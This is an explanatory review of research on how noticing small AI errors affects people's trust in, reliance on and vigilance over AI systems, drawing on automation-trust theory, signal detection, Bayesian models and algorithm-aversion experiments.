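# How small visible errors change people's trust in AI and their oversight of it

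## Trust, reliance and vigilance: what they mean and how they are measured

People who use or check an artificial intelligence (AI) system rarely know how reliable it is. They learn this from its output, largely from the mistakes they notice, most of which are minor. Psychologists and human-factors engineers studied how people learn this about autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. Their experiments test how noticing a mistake changes a person's opinion and use of a system, and whether the person gets better at catching the next one.

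Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how many items are on a packing list. The assistant gives 23, but the user counts 24. An hour later the user asks it for a contract clause that limits liability, and the draft reads well. Because of the miscount, the user might think less of the assistant, drop the draft and call a lawyer, or keep the draft and read it more carefully than usual. Each of these can happen without the others, and it is not obvious that any of them is warranted, since counting a list and drafting a clause have little in common.

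### Attitude, use and checking

Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how well a system will perform. Reliance is the act of using, accepting or paying for the system's output. Vigilance is the effort and skill the person puts into looking for errors.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes mostly from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, and sometimes as a behaviour. Lee and See separated these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but not rely on it, because there is no time to switch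 it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

In practice, people's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, reported that 84% of the software developers who answered that year's Stack Overflow poll used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. The poll did not track the same people across both years, so it cannot show that any one developer trusted the tools less while using them more. Interviews give more direct evidence about individuals. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who relied heavily on AI despite doubting its accuracy, and who avoided their teaching assistants for fear of looking stupid, even though they thought well of them. One student knew that AI makes mistakes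 but could check it without anyone judging, "so I use it way more than I probably should." The sample is very small, and Pal and colleagues recorded the students' stated preferences, not their behavior over a term. Still, the mechanism is plausible. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, likewise cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it.

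People who trust automation more can also be more vigilant. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to group people by their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the trusting group detected 53.4% of its failures and the distrustful group 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. The result conflicts with the assumption that trust by itself causes automation complacency, the insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works.

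Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes with capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a superb system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. After the miscount, a user with highly specific trust loses trust only in the assistant's counting, while one with unspecific trust also loses trust in its drafting and everything else it does. A person can also be well calibrated overall but not case by case. Someone who correctly believes that an assistant is right nine times in ten may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

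Lee and See distinguish what a system does (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose), and they note that people infer one from another. Such inferences can make an error in one task affect trust in another. The wrong count is a fact about performance. If the user concludes from it that the assistant skims whatever it reads, that is a belief about process, and it also applies to how the assistant read the contract clause.

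Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for the problems poor calibration causes in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which limited what the controllers could contribute. Studies of AI advice apply similar terms to individual outputs, where overreliance means accepting a wrong output and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

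### Visible, costly, hard

The miscount was easy to see, did no harm and came on a task that a child can do. These properties are separate, but a researcher who tries to vary one of them can easily vary another by accident.

A visible error is one that the user notices without special tools or later feedback, so visibility depends on the user as much as on the error. A lawyer may spot a clause that caps the wrong party's liability when nobody else does. A low-stakes error is one with slight consequences, whether or not anybody notices it. A misspelt name on two hundred printed wedding invitations is visible and expensive, while a wrong birth year for a minor poet, in a chat that nobody will reread, goes unnoticed and has little effect. Difficulty is a property of the task, but it can differ for people and AI. People tend to assume that what is easy or hard for them is also easy or hard for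 an AI, a habit known as human projection, which may make a failure at counting look more damning than it is.

Developers, at least, seem to distinguish between how easily they can spot an AI's errors and how much harm those errors could do when a survey lists the two separately. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of about 14,300 respondents said that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, 16% for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 7% even for important decisions. The survey's commentary describes the 48% as trusting AI only on tasks that are low-risk and easy to verify, although the answer they chose does not mention risk. It also reports that trust rose from 31% to 87% in a year, but the 87% includes everyone whose trust was conditional. Despite this caution, Stack Overflow's *The results of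 the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

### What experimenters record

The simplest measure is a trust rating, which is a number that a participant gives on a scale or the total from a questionnaire. Ratings are easy to collect and measure the attitude directly, but they are a poor guide to whether people rely on a system at the right moments. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached this conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. A user may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

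One common way to measure reliance is to show participants forecasts from an algorithm and from a person, often themselves, and make them choose which will determine their cash bonus. Much of the evidence for algorithm aversion, the preference for a human judge over a more accurate algorithm, comes from choices like this. The choice has real consequences, but it is comparative, so fewer participants can choose the algorithm because the person has come to look better. Willingness to pay, the most money a participant would give for a system's output, is a finer-grained measure.

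Where the answer is a number, researchers often compute the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a crowd numbers 200, sees an estimate of 300 and settles on 240 has moved 40% of the way to that estimate, a weight of 0.4. The weight is undefined if the first guess equals the advice. A high weight doesn't show that moving was wise, because the advice may have been bad.

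In yes-or-no decisions, reliance is hard to distinguish from agreement, because a participant who accepts a correct answer from the AI may have reached the same answer alone. To separate the two, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for an answer, showed them the advice, and then let them revise. The informative cases are those where the advice differs from the first answer. They show whether people who start wrong switch to correct advice, and whether people who start right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. However, this procedure makes people think a problem through before they see the AI's answer, which users of a drafting assistant seldom do. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the experiments tested novices and 7 simulated the AI, which limits how far the results apply to professionals using real systems.

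Vigilance needs its own measures. In some monitoring tasks, participants can open the raw information behind an automated report, such as gauge readings, and experimenters count how often they do. This count measures effort rather than skill, because a person can open every gauge and still miss the fault. Measuring skill requires both the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes).

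To measure either rate, experimenters must know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves, which has become harder. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test of how well job candidates work with AI. They instructed a current commercial model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, and it refused in all five trials. Refusals of this kind sometimes included an explanation that revealed the attempt to plant an error. Their test now uses separate code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

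### Suspicion and discernment

A catch rate is misleading on its own. For example, a reviewer might check 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and reject 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones, so that 87 verdicts are correct. The reviewer then sees the assistant make a silly mistake. In the next 100 outputs, 10 are again wrong, and the reviewer rejects 8 of those and 27 of the right ones. The catch rate has risen from 60% to 80%, which looks like better oversight, but the false rejection rate has risen from 10% to 30% and the number of correct verdicts has fallen to 71.

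Signal detection theory splits such a result into two parts, sensitivity and the decision criterion. Every output gives the reviewer a weak or strong impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When it is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The decision criterion is the strength of impression at which the reviewer starts rejecting outputs. It is usually measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to reject outputs and a negative one means the reviewer rejects them readily.

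Both come from the two rates. If z(p) converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Correct verdicts | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the error | 6 | 9 | 87 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
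| After seeing the error | 8 | 27 | 71 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Had the reviewer learned to spot errors | 8 | 9 | 89 | 2.12 | +0.22 |

The reviewer's criterion shifted a lot, while sensitivity barely changed. Each batch had only ten wrong outputs, so the standard error of each d′ is about 0.45, and the drop from 1.53 to 1.37 is well within sampling error. The reviewer became more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. The bottom row shows what learning would look like, with the same 8 wrong outputs caught and no additional correct ones rejected.

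Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this theory as a frame for human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring and adds that detection depends on whether the signs of trouble are accessible and timely, as well as on the overseer's attention, motivation and training. A low d′ may therefore reflect output with no noticeable signs of trouble. Peh and colleagues point out that a test of checking rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors caught. Their remedy is to mix true but surprising statements with the false ones and mark candidates down for changing the true ones.

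The number of correct verdicts is no better as a single score. A reviewer who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them would get 90 verdicts right, more than anyone in the table, but would miss all 10 errors.

Whether the extra suspicion was a mistake depends on how harmful each kind of error is. It led to 2 more catches and 18 more false rejections, so it was worthwhile if missing a wrong output is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. That would be absurd for a packing list, but it may well be true for a liability clause, since a cap that fails in court does far more harm than an hour spent needlessly on a sound draft. The best criterion also depends on how common wrong outputs are. If 10 outputs in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should reject an output only when their impression of it is at least nine times as likely to come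 from a wrong output as from a right one, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones 9 to 1. If 30 in 100 are wrong, that figure falls to about 2.3. A reviewer who has just seen an error may reasonably think errors are more common than they had assumed, and how much more common depends on how informative a single error is.

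## What one small error should teach an overseer, in theory

Two people each believe an assistant is right 95% of the time. One started using it yesterday, and the other has used it for months. Both now see it make the same mistake. The new user should lower their estimate by several points, while the experienced user should hardly change theirs.

Statisticians often represent such a belief as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a and b work like counts of right and wrong answers. The estimated success rate is a ÷ (a + b), and each new answer adds 1 to a if it is right or to b if it is wrong. The new user's belief might be Beta(19, 1), which gives an estimate of 95%. A wrong answer changes it to Beta(19, 2), and the estimate falls to 19 ÷ 21, or 90.5%. The experienced user's belief might be Beta(190, 10), which also gives 95%, but a wrong answer lowers the estimate only to 190 ÷ 201,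 or 94.5%. A large drop in trust after one error can therefore be rational for a new user but an overreaction for an experienced one, so researchers who find such a drop need to consider how much the participants had already seen before judging whether it was rational.

A failure should also lower the estimate much more than a success raises it. One more right answer would have raised the new user's estimate from 95% to only 95.2%, while the error lowered it by 19 times as much. Either user would need 19 right answers in a row to get back to 95%, so slow recovery of trust is not in itself irrational.

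The failure also justifies some extra suspicion. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold for rejecting an output starts at 19 to 1 for both users, compared with 9 to 1 in the earlier example. The failure lowers it to 9.5 to 1 for the new user, but only to about 17 to 1 for the experienced one.

People seem to learn fast at first and slowly later. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of twelve trivia questions and estimate, after each set, how many an AI system or another person had got right. Those who then saw the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and only slightly after that. Because the workers estimated scores for whole sets, the study didn't measure how people react to a single error.

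The beta calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that one success rate covers everything it does. If the developer has just replaced the underlying model, the experienced user's record is much weaker evidence, and that user should react to an error more like a new user would. The assumption of a single success rate is harder to defend, because it treats a miscounted packing list and a botched liability clause as the same event.

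### Easy failures and hard failures

Most people would find the miscount more damning, because counting is easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, formalise this intuition with their Ability Model, which they base on the statistics of standardised tests. Within a domain such as mathematics, the model gives each person or AI a single ability level, θ, and each task a single difficulty level, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

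They add a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Take an abler system θ′ and a weaker one θ, and a harder task δ′ and an easier one δ. The abler system's chance of success, divided by the weaker one's, must be at least as large on the harder task:

p(θ′, δ′) ÷ p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) ÷ p(θ, δ)

The same ratio for failures must be no larger on the easier task than on the harder one:

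[1 − p(θ′, δ)] ÷ [1 − p(θ, δ)] ≤ [1 − p(θ′, δ′)] ÷ [1 − p(θ, δ′)]

In words, success on a hard task is the stronger evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is the stronger evidence of low ability. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the inequality for failures the other way round, but their predictions require the version given here.)

Suppose a user thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that an assistant is capable rather than poor. A capable assistant fails an easy task 1% of the time and a hard task 40% of the time, while a poor one fails them 20% and 70% of the time. After a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the capable assistant's failure rate divided by the poor one's. If the task was easy, the odds become 9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.20), or 0.45 to 1, which is a 31% probability that the assistant is capable. If it was hard, they become 9 × (0.40 ÷ 0.70), or about 5.1 to 1, which is 84%.

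| Task | Capable system fails | Poor system fails | Probability that it is capable, after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 20% | 31% | 92% |
| Hard | 40% | 70% | 84% | 95% |

The easy failure should also raise the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant will fail the next hard task, from 43% to 61%. A hard failure would have raised it only to 45%. If the model is right, a user who discards the draft contract because of a miscounted packing list has a good reason.

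### When AI finds different things hard

The argument depends on the 1% and the 20%, and people learn what is easy by watching other people. An adult who cannot count to 24 probably cannot draft a contract either, but whether the same is true of an AI has to be tested.

Dreyfuss and Raux represent human projection with a weight between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for AI = weight × difficulty for people + (1 − weight) × true difficulty for AI

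The formula comes from a model of a user who first assumes that a task is about as hard for AI as for people, then gets a noisy indication of how hard it is for AI. The noisier the indication, the more weight the user gives to how hard the task is for people.

Now suppose that an AI's failures are unrelated to how hard people find a task. Suppose also that a capable system fails 20.5% of all tasks and a poor one fails 45%, which are the averages of the rates in the table. Any failure should then lower the probability that the system is capable from 90% to 80%. Failing an easy task is no more informative than failing a hard one, but a user who projects human difficulty onto the AI will still lower their estimate to 31% after an easy failure.

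Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems, and it solved 82% of them. It failed about as often on the problems most people solved as on those most people got wrong.

Later comparisons mostly find a partial match between what people and models find difficult. *HUME* (2025), a study of text-embedding tasks, reports an average rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), small reasoning models tended to fail on the same deliberately obscured code as people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. But models sometimes fail on items that most people get right. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit",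 while the models missed both 98% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better where people did better, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed.

Human difficulty is therefore a rough guide to AI difficulty, and its accuracy depends on the system and the task. In the example above, the right answer after an easy failure would lie somewhere between 31% and 80%. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would end up with more accurate beliefs but might take much longer to form them.

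Kelly and colleagues found that people expected AI performance to vary less across types of problem than human performance. An overseer who expects this uniformity, as if the AI had a single ability, will trust it less in every subject after seeing an error in one, even where its abilities are unrelated.

### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux show that further use need not correct these inferences. In their model, a firm has some tasks that people find easy and some that they find hard, and it can give each kind to people or to an AI. The firm knows how able people are but learns about the AI only from the tasks it gives it. It also projects fully, which means it assumes that what is easy or hard for people is likewise easy or hard for the AI.

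They look for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a choice the firm has no reason to change. The choice must be the best given the firm's belief about the AI's ability. That belief must fit the results of the choice at least as well as any other belief the firm's model allows, even if none fits well.

Suppose people succeed on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeds on 66% of both. Dreyfuss and Raux used these rates in a later experiment. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, giving the AI only the hard ones works best, with an overall success rate of 72%. A firm that tries this sees the AI beat people by 66% to 23% and concludes that the AI is more capable. In the Ability Model, a more capable system does better at everything, so the firm hands over the easy tasks as well, and overall success falls to 66%. If the AI had done worse than people on the tasks it was given,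 the firm would have withdrawn it from everything. Using AI for only one kind of task is therefore never an equilibrium, even when it is the most profitable choice.

Full adoption is an equilibrium if the AI's two success rates are high enough in combination. With the logistic curves common in test statistics, their sum must exceed the sum of the human rates. Here the AI's rates add up to 132 percentage points and the human rates to 101, so the firm stays with full adoption.

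Not adopting the AI is always an equilibrium, because a firm that never uses it sees nothing that could correct a low opinion of it. One silly mistake in a trial week could put a firm in this position, and it would never find out whether the mistake was typical. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a related model by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. Dreyfuss and Raux also extend their own model to AI that improves over time. In this extension, projection at first delays adoption, and then makes firms use AI even for tasks that people do better.

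The result depends on the firm never questioning its assumption that the easy tasks are easier for the AI. After full adoption, it would see the AI succeed on 66% of the easy tasks and 66% of the hard ones, which contradicts that assumption. By tallying the two kinds of task separately, the firm could find the best split. A real firm also has to notice failures before it can count them, whereas the firm in the model sees every outcome.

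### From a small error to a large one

These calculations leave out the stakes because the chance of failure depends on the system and the task, not on how much harm a failure would do. So an overseer can't tell from an error's harmlessness whether a harmful error is more or less likely. That depends on whether the same thing could cause both.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant tends to lose text near the end of long documents. If it does, it miscounts a long packing list half the time and omits something important from a contract 30% of the time. Otherwise, those rates are 5% and 2%. Before the miscount, the chance of a serious omission from the contract is 4.8%. After it, the chance that the assistant has this tendency rises to 53%, and the chance of the omission rises to 16.7%. If the miscount came from something that affects only counting, the chance of the omission would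 stay at 4.8%. Learning that the assistant skipped the last line of the list would therefore be more useful to an overseer than revising an estimate of its general ability.

Errors can also be linked because the inputs are alike. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line on which an AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task at x, between known points x₁ and x₂, the expected squared error is

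(x − x₁)(x₂ − x) ÷ (x₂ − x₁)

The AI's expected error is zero at the points it knows and largest halfway between them, and it grows with the width of the gap. An error therefore suggests that the task lies in a wide gap, where the AI is unreliable on neighbouring tasks too. Because the widths of the gaps are independent, the error is little guide to tasks in other gaps, beyond a hint about how much the AI knows overall. An error on one indemnity clause should worry a lawyer more about similar indemnity clauses than about a covering letter, if the clauses really are neighbours for the AI. Users often cannot tell whether two tasks are neighbours, since small changes of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

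Gans's model also explains why users meet more errors than an average would suggest. He compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the average weighted by time spent on each span is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. Better AI can therefore make fewer errors overall while the remaining ones stay just as concentrated.

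In Gans's model, stakes affect only the user's decision about whether to rely on the output. The output's value is 1 − (expected squared error ÷ q), where q is large if little is at stake or the output is easy to check. The same gap in the AI's knowledge may be tolerable for a packing list and unacceptable for a contract. After a small error, a user may reasonably keep using the assistant for low-stakes jobs and stop using it for similar high-stakes ones, without believing that it fails more often on the high-stakes ones.

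### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an overseer who knows exactly how reliable an assistant is can misjudge how much weight its answer deserves, because both may be relying on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who does not realise that an AI's recommendation already takes key test results into account, and so counts them twice. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

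Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend this model to include trust. A worker decides a yes-or-no question by adding up the evidence from their own knowledge and from the AI. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. Trust is a number by which the worker multiplies the AI's evidence, so 1 means no discount and 0.5 means half weight. (This makes it closer to reliance than to an attitude.) Capability measures how informative the worker's or the AI's evidence is. For a worker who ignores overlap completely, the AI starts to help only when

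AI's capability ÷ worker's capability > (trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust

If 90% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the worker's, the AI needs 80% of the worker's capability to help a worker with a trust of 1. It needs 87% at a trust of 1.5 but only 60% at a trust of 0.5, so too little trust can offset the double-counting of shared evidence.

The benefit may be tiny. If a worker is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI has 70% of the worker's capability and the same 90% overlap, Kong and colleagues' formula gives the worker an accuracy with the AI of 75.8% at full trust and 76.1% at half trust. The discount also doesn't correct the worker's mistaken assumption that the two sources are independent, so a discount that suits one degree of overlap will be wrong for another. Kong and colleagues also prove that undertrust cannot improve accuracy if the AI is at least as capable as the worker.

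Kong and colleagues' data, from an earlier experiment, suggest that undertrust usually lowered accuracy. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They gave the AI about 28.5% of the weight they should have. A simulated rule with better-calibrated trust would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points, but with Llama it did slightly worse than the real workers. A weak AI can harm a fully trusting worker who ignores overlap only if the overlap exceeds 50%, and Kong and colleagues estimated it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. They also rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely. These models are old, and the questions were school and university test items, so the figures may not apply to a lawyer with a current assistant.

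Kong and colleagues do not model how trust changes after an error, but their result bears on whether such a change improves decisions. Trusting an assistant too little after a miscount may help a user make better decisions if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the user already knows, but it makes decisions worse if the AI is strong and knows different things. If the user and the AI both rely on the same misleading precedent, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the user will not notice it. The errors that people notice may therefore come disproportionately from evidence they do not share with the AI.

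Trusting an AI too much can do more harm than trusting it too little. In Qi and Wang's model, workers divide limited effort among projects according to how capable they think the AI is. Workers who overestimate it may cut their effort so far that a larger, better AI lowers their total output. If they underestimate it, they spend too much effort on each project, but their output still rises, more slowly, as the AI improves.

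## Experiments in which people choose a forecaster after seeing it err

In theory, a new user has good reason to lose trust in a system after a few errors. Whether to stop using it is a separate decision, because the alternative may err more. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this decision in five experiments with 2,367 people. Most of those who had watched a statistical model make forecasts then chose to tie their bonus to the forecasts of a less accurate person. The paper made algorithm aversion a standard term, but many later experiments have found people favouring algorithms, including some experiments designed to reproduce the aversion. The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things.

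### A bet on the model or on oneself

In three of the experiments, participants played business school admissions officers. They read the application data of real former MBA students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. The actual ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's employer and success at work two years after graduation. A statistical model that the researchers had built from the same kind of data also made forecasts.

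The first experiment randomly assigned 361 participants to four groups. One group watched the model forecast the results of 15 students and saw the true result each time. A second group made its own 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were. A third group did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten forecasts.

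In another admissions experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied how they paid participants for accuracy. In a third experiment, 354 participants each saw exactly what a stranger from the first experiment had seen, then chose between that stranger and the model.

Participants in two online experiments, one with 410 people and one with 1,036, had a more predictable task. They ranked US states by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011, using facts such as each state's population rank and number of major airports. They had up to ten practice rounds, then made one paid forecast, which earned $1 if exact and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

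The model made errors, but it was more accurate than the participants. Their forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. In the larger airline experiment, the averages were 49 cents for the model and 30 cents for the participants.

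Dietvorst and colleagues published the choices as a bar chart. Two online lessons in research methods, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, recalculated these results from the original data for the first experiment and the larger airline experiment. The table also gives participants' average confidence in the model and in themselves, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

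| Results seen in practice | Admissions: chose the model | Confidence in model / self | Airline: chose the model | Confidence in model / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% (59 of 91) | 3.04 / 2.70 | 54% (145 of 267) | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Own | 63% (57 of 90) | 3.17 / 2.47 | 60% (157 of 261) | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Model's | 26% (23 of 90) | 2.49 / 2.60 | 44% (111 of 253) | 3.34 / 2.83 |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 2.63 / 2.66 | 42% (106 of 255) | 3.36 / 2.90 |

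In the admissions task, 64% of the people who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with 24% of those who had. In the airline task, the shares were 57% and 43%. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change people's choices.

Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better on average. Yet in all four experiments that allowed a comparison, people who had seen both sets chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the difference remained significant in three experiments but not in the smaller airline experiment (p = 0.11).

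Confidence in one's own judgement explains some of this. Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own. They were also less likely to choose the model when a forecast could earn the bonus by falling within 20 percentiles of the truth, because this easier target raised their confidence in themselves without changing their confidence in the model. But seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecast.

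Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment to check the smaller one, because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. *Replication report resources*, from the same lessons as *Reproducing the original findings*, mentions one published replication of it, by Jung and Seiter (2021), which found an effect of similar size.

### Losing confidence and losing money

No group watched the model make a run of perfect forecasts. Everyone who saw it err also learned roughly how accurate it was, and either seeing the errors or learning its accuracy could have made them less willing to choose it.

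Participants' beliefs suggest that what they learned about the model's accuracy mattered. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results estimated that 47% of the model's forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Judging from the bonuses, only about 18% did. People who had watched the model alone estimated 28%, and people who had seen both forecasters estimated 37%. Drops of this size are reasonable for new users. If they gave their initial estimate of 47% as much weight as 15 observed forecasts, then seeing 15 forecasts with an 18% success rate should have lowered it to 32%. Watching the model therefore brought people's trust closer to the model's actual accuracy, though their trust was still too high.

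People also overrated themselves. Those with no practice estimated that 37% of their own forecasts would succeed, but about 14% did. Those who had practised without seeing the model estimated 27%. So people did learn from their own errors, but they lowered their estimates for themselves less than their estimates for the model.

The model's advantage was also hard to see in the admissions task. At those success rates, the model would average 2.7 successful forecasts in 15 practice rounds, and the participant 2.1. Of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 29 did at least as well as the model. Those who had watched only the model had seen its errors but had no record of their own to compare with them. Some of these participants had reasonable evidence for their choice, even though they chose the less accurate forecaster.

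That defence is weaker for the airline task, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. In the larger experiment, participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks, when it was really about 4.4. They estimated their own at 8.3, which was about right. Participants with no practice had guessed 5.1 for the model, so seeing it forecast had made people underrate it. Those who had seen both still thought, on average, that the model was more accurate than they were, but 58% of them bet on themselves.

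Averages can hide people who believed the opposite, but Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern within individuals. Most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

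Dietvorst and colleagues calculated that lower confidence in the model partly explains why fewer participants chose it. However, participants rated their confidence only after choosing, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice. A fall in confidence also cannot by itself justify switching, because a participant who discovers that the model is much worse than expected should still choose it if the alternative is even worse.

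To separate the effect of visible errors from that of accuracy, an experiment would have to compare people who have seen the model err with people who haven't, when both groups know its accuracy equally well. A follow-up study allows a rough comparison, because its participants learned the model's average error before they saw any of its forecasts.

### Permission to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' scores on a mathematics test. They told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to choose between using the model unchanged and relying on themselves, 32% chose the model. This is closer to the 23–26% who chose the model after watching it in the earlier admissions task than to the 65% who chose it without seeing any results. Telling people a model's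 average error may therefore deter them about as much as showing them a series of mistakes, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the follow-up had no group that wasn't told the error rate.

Some of the other participants could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% of them chose the model. Others could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and 73% of them chose it. The first group moved the forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles on average, and only 39% of the second group used all ten overrides. Both groups forecast more accurately and earned more than people offered a model they couldn't change, most of whom had rejected it.

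In later experiments for the same paper, how much people were allowed to adjust the model's forecasts had little effect on how many chose the model. Being able to adjust them also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred, and made them more willing to keep using it after they saw the results. Over time, people with limited freedom to adjust did better than people with unlimited freedom.

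These results suggest that people in the original experiments were partly objecting to giving up control over the forecasts. Someone who picks an adjustable model keeps some say over every forecast, including the ones that look wrong, so people may choose such a model more often even if its errors bother them just as much. Other remedies also help, though the average benefit seems modest. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, found an overall effect size of 0.23.

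### When people weigh advice instead

The opposite result is called algorithm appreciation, which means giving the same advice more weight when it supposedly comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice, told some that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people, and measured how much weight they gave it.

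When 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved their guesses 45% of the way towards an algorithm's supposed estimate and 30% of the way towards other people's. The shifts were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predictions of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected the opposite.

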